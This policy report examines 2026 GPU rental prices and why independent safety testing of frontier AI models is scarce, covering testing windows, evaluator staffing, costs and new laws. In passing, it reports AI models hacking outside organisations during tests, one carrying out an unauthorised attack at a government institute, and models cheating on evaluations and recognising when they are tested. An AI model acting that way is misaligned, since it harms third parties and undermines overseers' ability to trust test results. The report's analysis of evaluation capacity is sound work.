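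Musk replied that Anthropic would very likely keep renting from SpaceX and wanted much more capacity, according to ITHome's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). But Anthropic's executives had told analysts that the agreement would not continue past the middle of 2027. Even if Anthropic returns the H200s, it may be replacing them with newer chips, so returning them would by itself be weak evidence of falling demand.

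Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that by late November, rents on Ornn's index were 24 percent below their recent peak for the B300 (another Blackwell chip), 16 percent below for the H200 and about 9 percent below for the B200. These falls were small compared with the earlier rises. A rent that climbs by 120 percent and then drops by 9 percent is still twice as high as at the start.

Prices for some long-term contracts may have fallen faster. One executive told The Information that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30 to 40 percent in a few weeks, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*. Eugene Cheah, head of Featherless AI, had just agreed to three-to-five-year leases at up to 20 percent below October's average. At an event for trading GPU contracts, 59 percent of participants were sellers and 23 percent were buyers. This evidence comes from a handful of people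 in a private market, and sellers have more reason than buyers to attend such an event.

In early December, brokers described AI developers trying to sublet capacity, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. One was a well-known startup earning tens of millions of dollars a month from its main AI business, according to World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*.

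The easing may not have reached the largest customers. Musk said rents were falling for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs but rising for large, well-connected clusters suited to training. He has an interest in saying so, but the difference is plausible because a developer can't assemble one large training cluster from many small ones.

### Why chips sit idle under long contracts

Chips can sit idle during a shortage because developers lease compute for years, while their needs change from month to month. Suppose one developer leases 1,000 GPUs for three years but needs only 600 during a six-week gap between training runs. Another developer needs 400 GPUs for those six weeks. The first could earn about $950,000 by subletting its spare chips at $2.35 per GPU-hour.

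A developer with spare chips may still prefer to leave them idle. Its contract may forbid subletting, and it would have to find a tenant and keep the tenant's data separate from its own. It might also need the chips back early, and in a sold-out market it couldn't replace them. SemiAnalysis found in spring that customers kept their on-demand chips even as prices rose, which resembles how depositors behave in a bank run. Large AI developers also renewed the leases on their old H100 and H200 clusters, so smaller companies couldn't rent those chips.

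When rents fall, the developer has less reason to keep its leased chips, because it can expect to find replacements. Many leaseholders may then try to sublet at once. Chips that were off the market in spring can return in autumn, making supply seem to jump even if nobody has built anything new. The reverse happens when customers worry about a shortage. World Journal cites a similar reading of the November easing from TechCrunch, which suggested that compute was badly distributed and that demand may not have weakened.

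Nobody has a good estimate of how much capacity sits idle in this way. TechRadar's opinion piece *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* takes its headline figure from the software company Cast AI, which studied about 23,000 clusters on three large clouds. The author works for io.net, a company that rents out spare chips. The figure is also a poor guide to how many idle GPUs another user could have rented, because a GPU can be nearly idle while someone's job still occupies it, as on the Princeton cluster.

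Some chips are idle because they lack electricity. Amazon has stored billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs in warehouses, partly because it doesn't have enough power to run them, according to The Daily Upside's *Another Neocloud Meltdown Means Little to Big Tech’s Big Plans*. Older data centres can't always take new chips, because many were built for about 20 kilowatts per rack and a rack of Nvidia's current Blackwell systems draws 120 to 140.

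### Shortage or glut?

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) argues that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Its estimate of supply covers about 3.4 million Blackwell chips, which made up roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and assumes they all run one large open model, Kimi K2.6. For each batch of requests, it calculates how long the chips take to do the arithmetic and how long to move the data, and treats the longer time as the limit. It then adjusts the results to match 111 real test runs.

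On this estimate, the chips could produce 20 billion output tokens per second if each request contained 8,000 input tokens, but only 500 million if each contained 128,000. The difference matters because coding agents often work with long inputs. Epoch AI expects capacity to grow 3.4-fold per year.

It has no direct measure of demand, but Google's token counts and an outside estimate for all providers have both grown about tenfold per year. If demand keeps growing at that rate, the ratio of demand to capacity will almost triple each year. Even if demand were a tenth of capacity today, it would overtake capacity in just over two years.

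These trends don't show whether chips are short in any particular month. Epoch AI estimates that the Blackwell chips in place at the end of 2025 could have handled all the world's tokens at short and medium input lengths, yet the rental market sold out a few months later. Both can be true because developers use many chips for research and training, leading models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6, and one company may not be able to use another's spare chips. Epoch AI also warns that token counts don't show how large the models are, and that smaller models may take over some of the work.

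The case for a glut is based on prices, spending and planned construction. Rental indices measure the current price of an extra chip, but most of their data come from specialised AI clouds, while the largest cloud companies account for most GPU demand. World Journal reports that spending data from OpenRouter and the payments company Ramp suggest total AI spending has stalled, partly because use hasn't grown enough to offset cheaper tokens.

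Demand for chips can grow even when spending is flat. If the price per token halves and people use twice as many tokens, spending stays the same, but the number of chips needed doubles unless each token also takes less computing. Stalled spending is therefore a clearer warning for companies that borrowed to buy chips than for anyone trying to predict queues for compute.

SemiAnalysis expects 51 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity outside China in 2027, about double the 2026 figure, The Daily Upside reports. New US rules may also add to supply in the short term. They stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and SemiAnalysis expects some of those chips to go to the United States instead, according to Parekh.

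However, Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, told Hindustan Times that many announced projects for new capacity end up smaller or never happen. Memory is also still scarce. Server makers have asked some customers to pay 25 to 45 percent more after signing a contract, according to TechRadar's *AI server giants including HPE, Dell and more are reportedly hiking prices*, and the memory maker Micron expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 and 2028.

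RenewEconomy's *Spitting chips* gives a middle forecast, in which supply catches up with demand around 2028 and then exceeds it for a while. The November easing is too recent to rule out any of these forecasts. The fall in rents for small clusters matters more for urgent needs, because startups and safety testers that need chips for a few weeks usually rent small clusters.

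## Why is outside safety testing scarce when several models are ready at once?

Developers that finish models in the same month approach the same few outside evaluators, which worsens shortages, mainly of staff and access to the models. Cheaper small clusters would ease only the shortage of compute.

### Time and access

The testers who told Axios in July 2026 that they had days instead of weeks gave few details, but some evaluators now publish details of their tests. Several follow AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside tests, which says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Huo reports that SecureBio agreed to five business days for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reduced the scope of its assessment, and ended up with four days.

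Testing time was also short for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, which SecureBio (2026) could use from April 2 to April 9. Three of its biologists questioned the model by hand for about 22 hours in total, or roughly one working day each. They didn't systematically test whether users could trick the model into dropping its safeguards, so they couldn't say whether a highly motivated user would succeed.

Some testing windows are longer. SecureBio had 15 weekdays between first access to GPT-6.2 Astra and its final report, which is much closer to the standard.

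Evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI models can do. One evaluation can take that long. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete on its own. Staff first connect to the model and try it on a small set of tasks to find the tools and settings that bring out its abilities. They then run it six times on each task in a larger set, for a total of about 1,000 runs.

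These runs would take about a day if nothing went wrong, but software breaks or a task turns out to be faulty, and staff have to restart some runs. Several reviewers then check suspicious runs by hand, because models sometimes find ways to score well without doing the task. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks, so with 10 to 14 days' notice, a team can usually evaluate one model before release but would struggle to evaluate two that arrive on the same day. Lawrence Chan told Axios that models are starting to cheat more and to recognise when they are being tested, so the manual checks may take longer in future.

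A shared connection can cause a surge even with only one launch. Suppose each evaluator needs 1,000 two-hour runs, and the developer's connection supports 100 runs at once. A single evaluator would finish in 20 hours. Four evaluators sharing the connection equally would each need 80 of the 96 hours in a four-day window, even if no run failed. Giving each evaluator a separate connection would solve the problem without adding testers.

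### Staff

METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, according to its own list of partners. CNBC (2026) reports that METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026.

METR seems to have enough money to grow. In August, it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Even before that, its chief executive, Beth Barnes, had said that the constraint was talent, not money, according to Business Standard. METR had around 35 employees at the time and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. At that top salary, $71 million would pay 50 people for almost three years, though METR has other costs.

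Hiring is difficult partly because developers need the same skills. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on AI evaluations for the British government, told Huo that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. An evaluator that wants to avoid conflicts of interest may therefore have even fewer people to assign to a particular model.

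Barnes's statement applies to an unusually well-funded evaluator. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that donations to the field are unpredictable and too small to support the testing it needs. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, also told CNBC that money is the problem. An evaluator that charges the developer has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it free access to models.

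Evaluators can expand their teams within a year or so. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio tripled its AI staff in 2025 and can now run more large projects in parallel. Vals AI, which measures how well models perform industry tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026. But neither example suggests that an evaluator could find and train a virologist between a model's announcement and its release.

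Evaluators also have more kinds of work to do. METR lists nine reports on particular models in 2025 and two in 2026 up to late September, while its other assessments, such as reviews of developers' own risk reports, rose from two to five. These assessments can reveal problems that a test of a single model would miss, but they require many of the same people. Other evaluators also have long commitments. For example, six people from Apollo Research will spend four months embedded at OpenAI, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

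### The cost of tests

Testing an AI agent costs much more than asking a model a list of questions, because the agent may take hundreds of steps to complete one task. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives the example of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents whose organisers spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). That averages less than $2 per run, but the cost of running one agent through a whole benchmark varies enormously.

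| Benchmark | One evaluation | Price |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | A set of general assistant tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicating 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

The ranges are wide because the price depends on the model, the software that connects it to its tools, and how much text it may process. Spending more doesn't reliably give better results. On GAIA, one agent cost $2,828 and answered 28.5 percent of the tasks correctly, while another cost $1,686 and answered 57.6 percent.

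Most of these prices cover a single attempt at each task, and a single attempt can be misleading. In one customer-service benchmark, an agent's success rate fell from 60 percent to 25 percent when it had to succeed in all eight attempts. Repetition also matters when testers look for a dangerous ability. If a model succeeds in 10 percent of attempts, a single attempt misses the ability 90 percent of the time, while eight attempts miss it only 43 percent of the time.

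Eight repetitions would raise the leaderboard's bill to about $320,000, or $36,000 per model. If five models were ready at once, the tests would cost about $180,000. METR could afford that, but many university groups couldn't. High prices therefore do more to keep out new testers than to slow the best-funded ones.

An evaluator with little money can run fewer or shorter attempts, but the results may make a model look safer than it is. In July 2026, AISI warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's hacking abilities, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

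### The same few evaluators

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* matched every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that carried it out and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68 percent were internal. The other 166 or so average roughly two per system card, compared with nearly five internal ones.

Several developers use the same outside evaluators, some of which receive funding from developers whose models they help evaluate. A small set of donors, companies and government bodies provides much of the money, and researchers found that funding was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. If one large funder withdrew, several evaluators could lose capacity at once.

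The mapping covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. Counting evaluations also gives a short automated test the same weight as weeks of expert work, so the outside share of testing effort could be higher or lower than 32 percent.

There are few alternatives to the well-known outside evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a small number of specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, which often focus on particular risks. Andrew Freedman, head of the policy nonprofit Fathom, told Huo that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

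Developers also have no accreditation to rely on when judging an unfamiliar evaluator. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* notes that neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit AI evaluators exist yet. This probably adds to the queue at well-known evaluators, because a developer in a hurry has little time to check whether an unfamiliar evaluator's work is reliable.

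### Government testers

Governments have added some testing capacity. The UK AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding, and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute has roughly 100 employees and that they have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested.

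AISI tested more than 30 advanced models in about two years, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of the institute's review of 2025. That averages one model every three and a half weeks, but the November releases from Anthropic and OpenAI were eight days apart. AISI can test several models in parallel, but its 100 technical staff also do research and are split across hacking, chemistry, biology and other subjects, which leaves a much smaller group able to run any one kind of test.

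The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models before release, but neither CAISI nor AISI can require developers to allow the tests it chooses. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not verify whether GPT-5.5's final safeguards worked, and that developers are not obliged to follow testers' recommendations.

The European Commission hires private testers. SecureBio and EquiStamp belong to a group led by the nonprofit FAR.AI that will help the Commission monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI. The contract may pay for new staff, but until they are trained, the Commission and the developers will be asking for the same experts' time.

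### How incidents deepen the shortage

Incidents create urgent work for people who would otherwise be testing models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to investigate, and METR published the findings on August 26. Staff at Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, also worked on the investigation.

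METR was busy with other work, so three people is more than it may sound. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a risk assessment exercise that ran from August to October, and METR published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22. METR (2026) also wrote that it had investigated two attempts by outsiders to get into its systems earlier in the year. Its staff had also begun checking whether any models had hacked third parties during METR's past evaluations, and an initial scan found no evidence that they had.

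The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had to do similar work. On October 23, it published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had carried out an unauthorised attack during an incident at the institute. Such investigations can improve later tests, but they are hard to postpone, and the people best placed to do them are often those who know the models and test systems well.

Incidents can also make each test slower, because evaluators may need to isolate the model more strictly and have more staff watch it. Like retests, this extra work can lengthen waits sharply when teams are already busy.

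A developer can also respond to an incident by stopping tests. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations in July 2026, the same month it disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. Halting may well be the safest choice, but it reduces testing capacity even though no testers have left the field.

A halt in testing can cause delays even after testing resumes. Suppose a team can test one model a week and normally receives 0.8 requests a week. If it stops for four weeks, about three requests pile up. Once it restarts, the team can fit in only one extra test every five weeks, so it needs about 16 weeks to clear the backlog. In practice, some developers would release their models without waiting.

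Such a halt could spread from one developer to others if they depend on the same contractor. OpenAI and Anthropic have both cited work by the security company Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) in system cards. If a contractor like this finds a fault in its test environment, all its customers may have reason to stop at the same time. They would then look for replacements among the same few cyber specialists.

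Irregular was still testing leading models after July, so the summer's incidents didn't remove it from the pool of outside testers, at least for OpenAI. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a sharp increase in hacking ability over OpenAI's previous model, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra names the company again.

### Is access the real limit?

Chan blames short windows, limited connections and expensive benchmarks on the fact that access is voluntary. Evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies, so they can't easily refuse poor conditions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar point to Huo, saying that the companies have all the bargaining power. On this view, hiring more testers wouldn't help much, because developers would still decide when testing starts and ends.

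The testing of GPT-6 Astra supports this argument. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks, yet SecureBio got only four business days to test the model. Perhaps no version was ready for outside testing during most of the delay, but the number of biologists at SecureBio can't explain why it got less time than OpenAI had agreed to.

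The order of the tests can also depend on the developer. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers the model's biological abilities before release, but SecureBio assessed the biology safeguards only after OpenAI had given the model to a limited set of organisations. The safeguarded model refused 66 percent of high-risk requests, while the best models refuse over 90 percent. More staff would not have produced that result sooner unless OpenAI had also made the safeguards available earlier.

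OpenAI's written policy gives it a lot of discretion over outside testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which OpenAI promises outside evaluation only if it decides that a model needs deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Developers can also withhold access to some systems entirely. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that most outside evaluators have had no access to the live internal systems in which developers use their own models.

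Evaluators also fall behind on models that anyone can use, so a lack of access can't explain every gap. After its update of May 8, 2026, METR's page on task length still had no measurements for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, all of which were public. METR says it sometimes has to skip models because its capacity is limited.

DeepSeek's open models provide another check because no developer was restricting METR's access to them. DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024 and R1 on January 20, 2025. METR evaluated both without the company's involvement and published its reports on February 12 and March 5, about six to seven weeks after each release.

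METR may have considered these models less urgent, since it prioritizes evaluations that inform judgements about risk. It may also have seen less value in measuring the newest models, because its current tasks can't reliably measure their ability to do work that takes humans more than 16 hours. But setting priorities is a sign of limited capacity, and it fits with Barnes's difficulty in hiring.

Short testing windows can also hide a shortage of staff. Suppose two biology teams receive 20 models a year, at random times over 50 working weeks. If developers allow four business days per model, the teams are busy only 16 percent of the time, and the average wait for a team is under an hour by the Erlang C formula. If developers allow 20 business days and the teams use all of them, the teams are busy 80 percent of the time and the average wait is about seven weeks.

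A developer that gives testers more time will get a more thorough test, with little effect on other developers. If all developers do this, they will soon need more testers, especially when their launches coincide. Evidence from 2026 suggests that access often limits testing more than staffing does for a single launch, but that staffing matters more when several models arrive together.

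## What happens when a test is required and no tester is free?

Most outside testing in 2026 was voluntary, so a developer that couldn't find a free evaluator could release its model anyway. Lawmakers have now begun to require outside checks. When all the qualified people are busy, a required check can end in one of four ways:

- The release waits until someone is free.
- An evaluator does a shorter test, as SecureBio did with GPT-6 Astra.
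- The developer relies on its own tests.
- The rule or the regulator waives the requirement.

The last two often go together, because a rule that waives the outside test usually still expects an internal one.

The outcome also depends on whether the law requires a test or an audit. A test examines a particular model, so it naturally comes before a release. An audit, usually annual, checks whether a developer has followed its own safety procedures, and a release can go ahead while the audit is under way.

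### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks that could harm large numbers of people. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show they comply by signing a code of practice or by using other methods. The rules have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026.

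The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer's own staff must test the model for each risk, and qualified outside evaluators must also test it unless one of two exceptions applies.

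One provision covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already passed a full assessment. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. This saves testers' time on small updates, but a model that is much better at hacking or biology would not qualify.

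The other exception applies when a developer can't find an evaluator. The developer must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. If it still can't appoint one, it can go ahead with its own tests, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

In practice, this could mean a wider safety margin. Suppose a developer's own tests put a model just below its limit for biological risk. If no outside tester could check that result, the developer might add safeguards or restrict who can use the model instead of releasing it as planned. But the appendix on evaluations doesn't specify how much wider the margin should be, and the developer makes the first judgement itself. The appendix also doesn't require the developer to arrange the missed test after release,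 although the Code does require developers to monitor their models on the market.

It is also unclear what counts as failing to find an evaluator. The Code defines a qualified evaluator by expertise, information security and willingness to keep secrets. If the only qualified team can't start for six weeks, the Code doesn't specify whether the developer must wait. It also sets no minimum fee that a developer must offer.

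The Code requires developers to give evaluators adequate time, and gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. A developer that offered four days and got no replies would therefore have a weak case for the exception. Oddly, a developer that settled for a four-day outside test might not comply, even though one that searched properly and found nobody might comply with no outside test.

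A 20-day call followed by a 20-day test takes about eight weeks. Developers can run the call while they are still training the model, so searching early doesn't have to delay a release. A developer that starts looking only when the model is ready can't claim the exception straight away, so the Code delays the release.

The Code sets no common calendar deadline for these tests, so demand follows launches and surges when launches cluster. One clause could cause an additional surge by creating work on several models at once. If a model that others were compared with turns out to be less safe than its developer thought, the developer has six months to find another model for comparison or complete the assessments it skipped.

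### Illinois and California

Illinois's SB 315 was the first state law to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Cooley, 2026). The comparable laws in California and New York don't require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

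A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance with the law and assesses the developer's internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a summary of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

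The audit is required every year rather than before each release, so a developer that struggles to find an auditor could still release models but would risk breaking the law. Because the requirement starts on the same date for all developers, they are likely to want audits at the same time. Suppose eight developers each need a three-month audit and only four teams are qualified to do one. Each team would be busy for only half the year, but if all eight developers want to start in January, four must wait until April. The same queue could form every January.

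For companies that reach the revenue threshold later, the start date is 90 days after they qualify. That spreads demand a little, but 90 days is a short time to find an auditor if the known ones are fully booked.

California's SB 813, which takes effect on January 1, sets up a framework for independent verification organisations to assess AI systems and models, according to the office of Senator McNerney, who sponsored the bill. Participation is voluntary, so in a shortage developers would decide whether to wait or go ahead without an assessment.

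Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports. An earlier version included minimum standards for AI audits under any state law, according to an analysis by the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization (2025). A registry could shorten the queue at well-known evaluators by helping developers find others. But it doesn't add any auditors, and being listed is only weak evidence that someone can test a model's knowledge of virology.

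### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill before the US Congress, deals more directly with a shortage of assessors. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July with sponsors from both parties. In September, it was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The bill has two levels of outside review. A "large" developer has had revenue of more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. A "very large" developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It would also need a licensed verifier to continuously assess whether its safety measures are good enough, with a report at least every six months.

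The duty to hire a verifier starts one year after the government first licenses one "with capacity to accept an engagement", so developers wouldn't break the law merely because no verifier existed. But one verifier with room for one client is enough to start the one-year period for every developer. If five developers qualify and the verifier takes one, the other four have a year to find verifiers that may not exist yet. The bill's section on verification has no exception for developers that can't find one, and the penalty is up to $1 million per day.

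The yearly audit has no capacity condition. Existing large developers would have to hire their first auditors within a year of the bill becoming law. If it became law in January 2027, the deadline would fall in January 2028, the same month the Illinois audits start. One auditor might be able to do both jobs, or Congress might override the state law.

Incidents could also cause surges under the bill. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious safety failure. A verifier that concluded an earlier finding was no longer valid would have seven days to submit a new report. If someone discovered a trick that defeated several developers' safeguards, those developers' verifiers could all have urgent reports to write in the same week. Verifiers could subcontract specialist work, but this would help only if the specialists weren't already working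 for another verifier.

The bill doesn't require a favourable report before a release. The government could issue an emergency order suspending a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a missing assessment would not automatically stop a release. Congress would learn about a shortage because the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, would report every year on the number of verifiers and their capacity to meet demand.

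### Voluntary federal commitments

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026, calls for an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check whether each company's safety controls work. The accord creates no new legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. A company that can't find an auditor or evaluator could therefore wait, or accept a narrow review and still say it has kept its promise.

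An executive order that Trump signed in June also asks developers to give federal agencies a month of access to models before release, down from 90 days in a draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The shorter period reduces the delay for developers but gives government testers less time to test several models in turn. In September, a coalition urged the White House to release the framework for these reviews, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The framework was still secret, so outsiders couldn't check what it said about busy periods.

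| Rule | Who is covered | First deadline | If nobody is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Signatories with the most capable models | Before each release | After an early search, the developer relies on its own tests |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | January 1, 2028 | The audit is late, but models can still be released |
| California SB 813 | Developers that volunteer | None | The developer decides |
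| FRONTIER Act audit (proposed) | Large developers | One year after the bill becomes law | No exception, but models can still be released |
| FRONTIER Act verifier (proposed) | Very large developers | One year after the first available verifier gets a licence | No exception after that date, but models can still be released |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Voluntary | The company decides |

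None of these rules would delay a model's release until an outside tester was available. Other industries have tried stricter rules, and their experience suggests what might happen if AI regulators did the same.

### The backlog in medical devices

In the EU, a company can't sell most medium- and high-risk medical devices until a notified body, an organisation approved by a national authority, has certified them. A French company sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone even though a notified body had approved its quality controls, which exposed weaknesses in this system. In 2017, the EU adopted stricter rules, the Medical Device Regulation, which required notified bodies to qualify again and manufacturers to get new certificates for products already on sale.

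Only 36 notified bodies had qualified by January 2023, compared with roughly 80 under the old rules a decade earlier. Old certificates would all expire by late May 2024, and many would expire at about the same time because manufacturers had renewed them shortly before the new rules applied. In 2022, notified bodies counted 22,793 old certificates, of which 17,095 (75 percent) would expire in the first five months of 2024.

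By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new rules and received 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission's proposal for an extension. At that rate, notified bodies expected to have issued about 7,000 certificates by the May 2024 deadline. Certification commonly took 13 to 18 months, so a manufacturer that applied at the end of 2022 could easily miss it. Notified bodies attributed part of the delay to incomplete applications, which more staff would not have fixed.

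The EU had already delayed the start of the new rules by a year, to May 2021, because of the pandemic. In March 2023, it let old certificates remain valid until the end of 2027 for the highest-risk devices and the end of 2028 for most others. A separate law in 2024 extended the deadlines for laboratory tests, such as those for blood infections, to between 2027 and 2029.

The 2023 extension gave manufacturers more time only if they applied to a notified body by May 2024, signed a contract with one by September 2024, and made no significant changes to the device's design or purpose. The EU Code's exception for AI developers is more generous, because a developer that finds no evaluator doesn't have to book a test for later.

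These conditions also created a new deadline, and applications surged. By October 2024, manufacturers had submitted more than 28,000 applications and received more than 10,000 certificates. Notified bodies had issued at least five times as many certificates as two years earlier, but the gap between applications and certificates had more than doubled. That gap includes applications that manufacturers withdrew or notified bodies refused.

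The extension kept familiar products in hospitals, but it also let devices stay on sale for years without the stricter checks that the EU had considered necessary. That was easier to defend for devices doctors had long used than it would be for a new AI model, which has no safety record. New medical devices got no extension and had to wait for a certificate.

### Deadlines for drug reviewers

US drug regulation makes companies wait for a review but gives the reviewer a deadline. A company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Reviews were slow by the early 1990s, so a 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency agreed to decide on most applications by a deadline, initially twelve months for ordinary drugs and six for priority ones. If it missed a deadline, the drug still wasn't approved, but the agency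 risked criticism from Congress, which had to renew the fees every five years.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn examined the effects in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), published in the New England Journal of Medicine. They first compared the timing of approvals before and after the law, and found that decisions under the new system clustered in the weeks just before the deadlines. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, and checked which had safety problems later. Their original estimates were:

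| Later event | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means, for example, that if 1 percent of the other drugs were withdrawn, about 5 percent of the drugs approved just before a deadline would be. The confidence intervals are very wide because few drugs are ever withdrawn, so a handful of cases can change the result.

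That made errors in the data important. The journal later published a correction and an exchange of letters. FDA staff disputed how the study had classified some drugs and found no clear link using the agency's own records. Carpenter and his colleagues revised their data and maintained that the link was still there. Carpenter and three other co-authors found a similar pattern in a 2012 paper, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, but this wasn't an independent check.

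Even if the link is real, haste may not be the cause. Reviewers may need all the allotted time for drugs with ambiguous evidence, and those drugs could be riskier no matter when they are approved. Berndt and colleagues also found in 2005 that safety withdrawals had not clearly become more common after the 1992 law. The deadlines may still have caused harm, which extra reviewers may have offset by improving other decisions.

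There is better evidence for the clustering than for its effect on safety. The clustering is relevant to the FRONTIER Act, which would give a developer 14 days after an assessment to describe how it will fix any problems, and then give the verifier seven days to judge whether the plan is adequate. A verifier with several clients may meet that deadline by reviewing plans less closely, so the shortage would not be visible as a queue.

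### Should a release wait?

One way to compare the rules is to ask when waiting is worth its cost. Let p be the chance that an outside test would prevent a serious harm that the developer's own tests missed, h the size of that harm, W the wait in weeks, and L the cost of each week's delay to everyone affected. Waiting is worthwhile on average if:

p × h > L × W

In a made-up case, a test has a 2 percent chance of preventing $5 billion of harm, so it is worth $100 million. If each week of delay costs $20 million, it is worth waiting up to five weeks for a tester. But if the developer bears the whole cost of the delay and only a tenth of the harm, the test is worth just $10 million to the developer, who would wait at most half a week. This is the basic argument against letting the developer decide how long to wait.

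A strict rule also gives developers a reason to prevent shortages. If a missing test can hold up a profitable model, a developer will book testers early, give them better access and help pay for more of them. Under a lenient rule, a developer loses little when testers are scarce and may even benefit. It could offer testers unattractive terms, ask at the last minute, or hire away an evaluator's best staff, then point out that nobody was available. Even a developer that did none of this deliberately would have little reason to fix the shortage.

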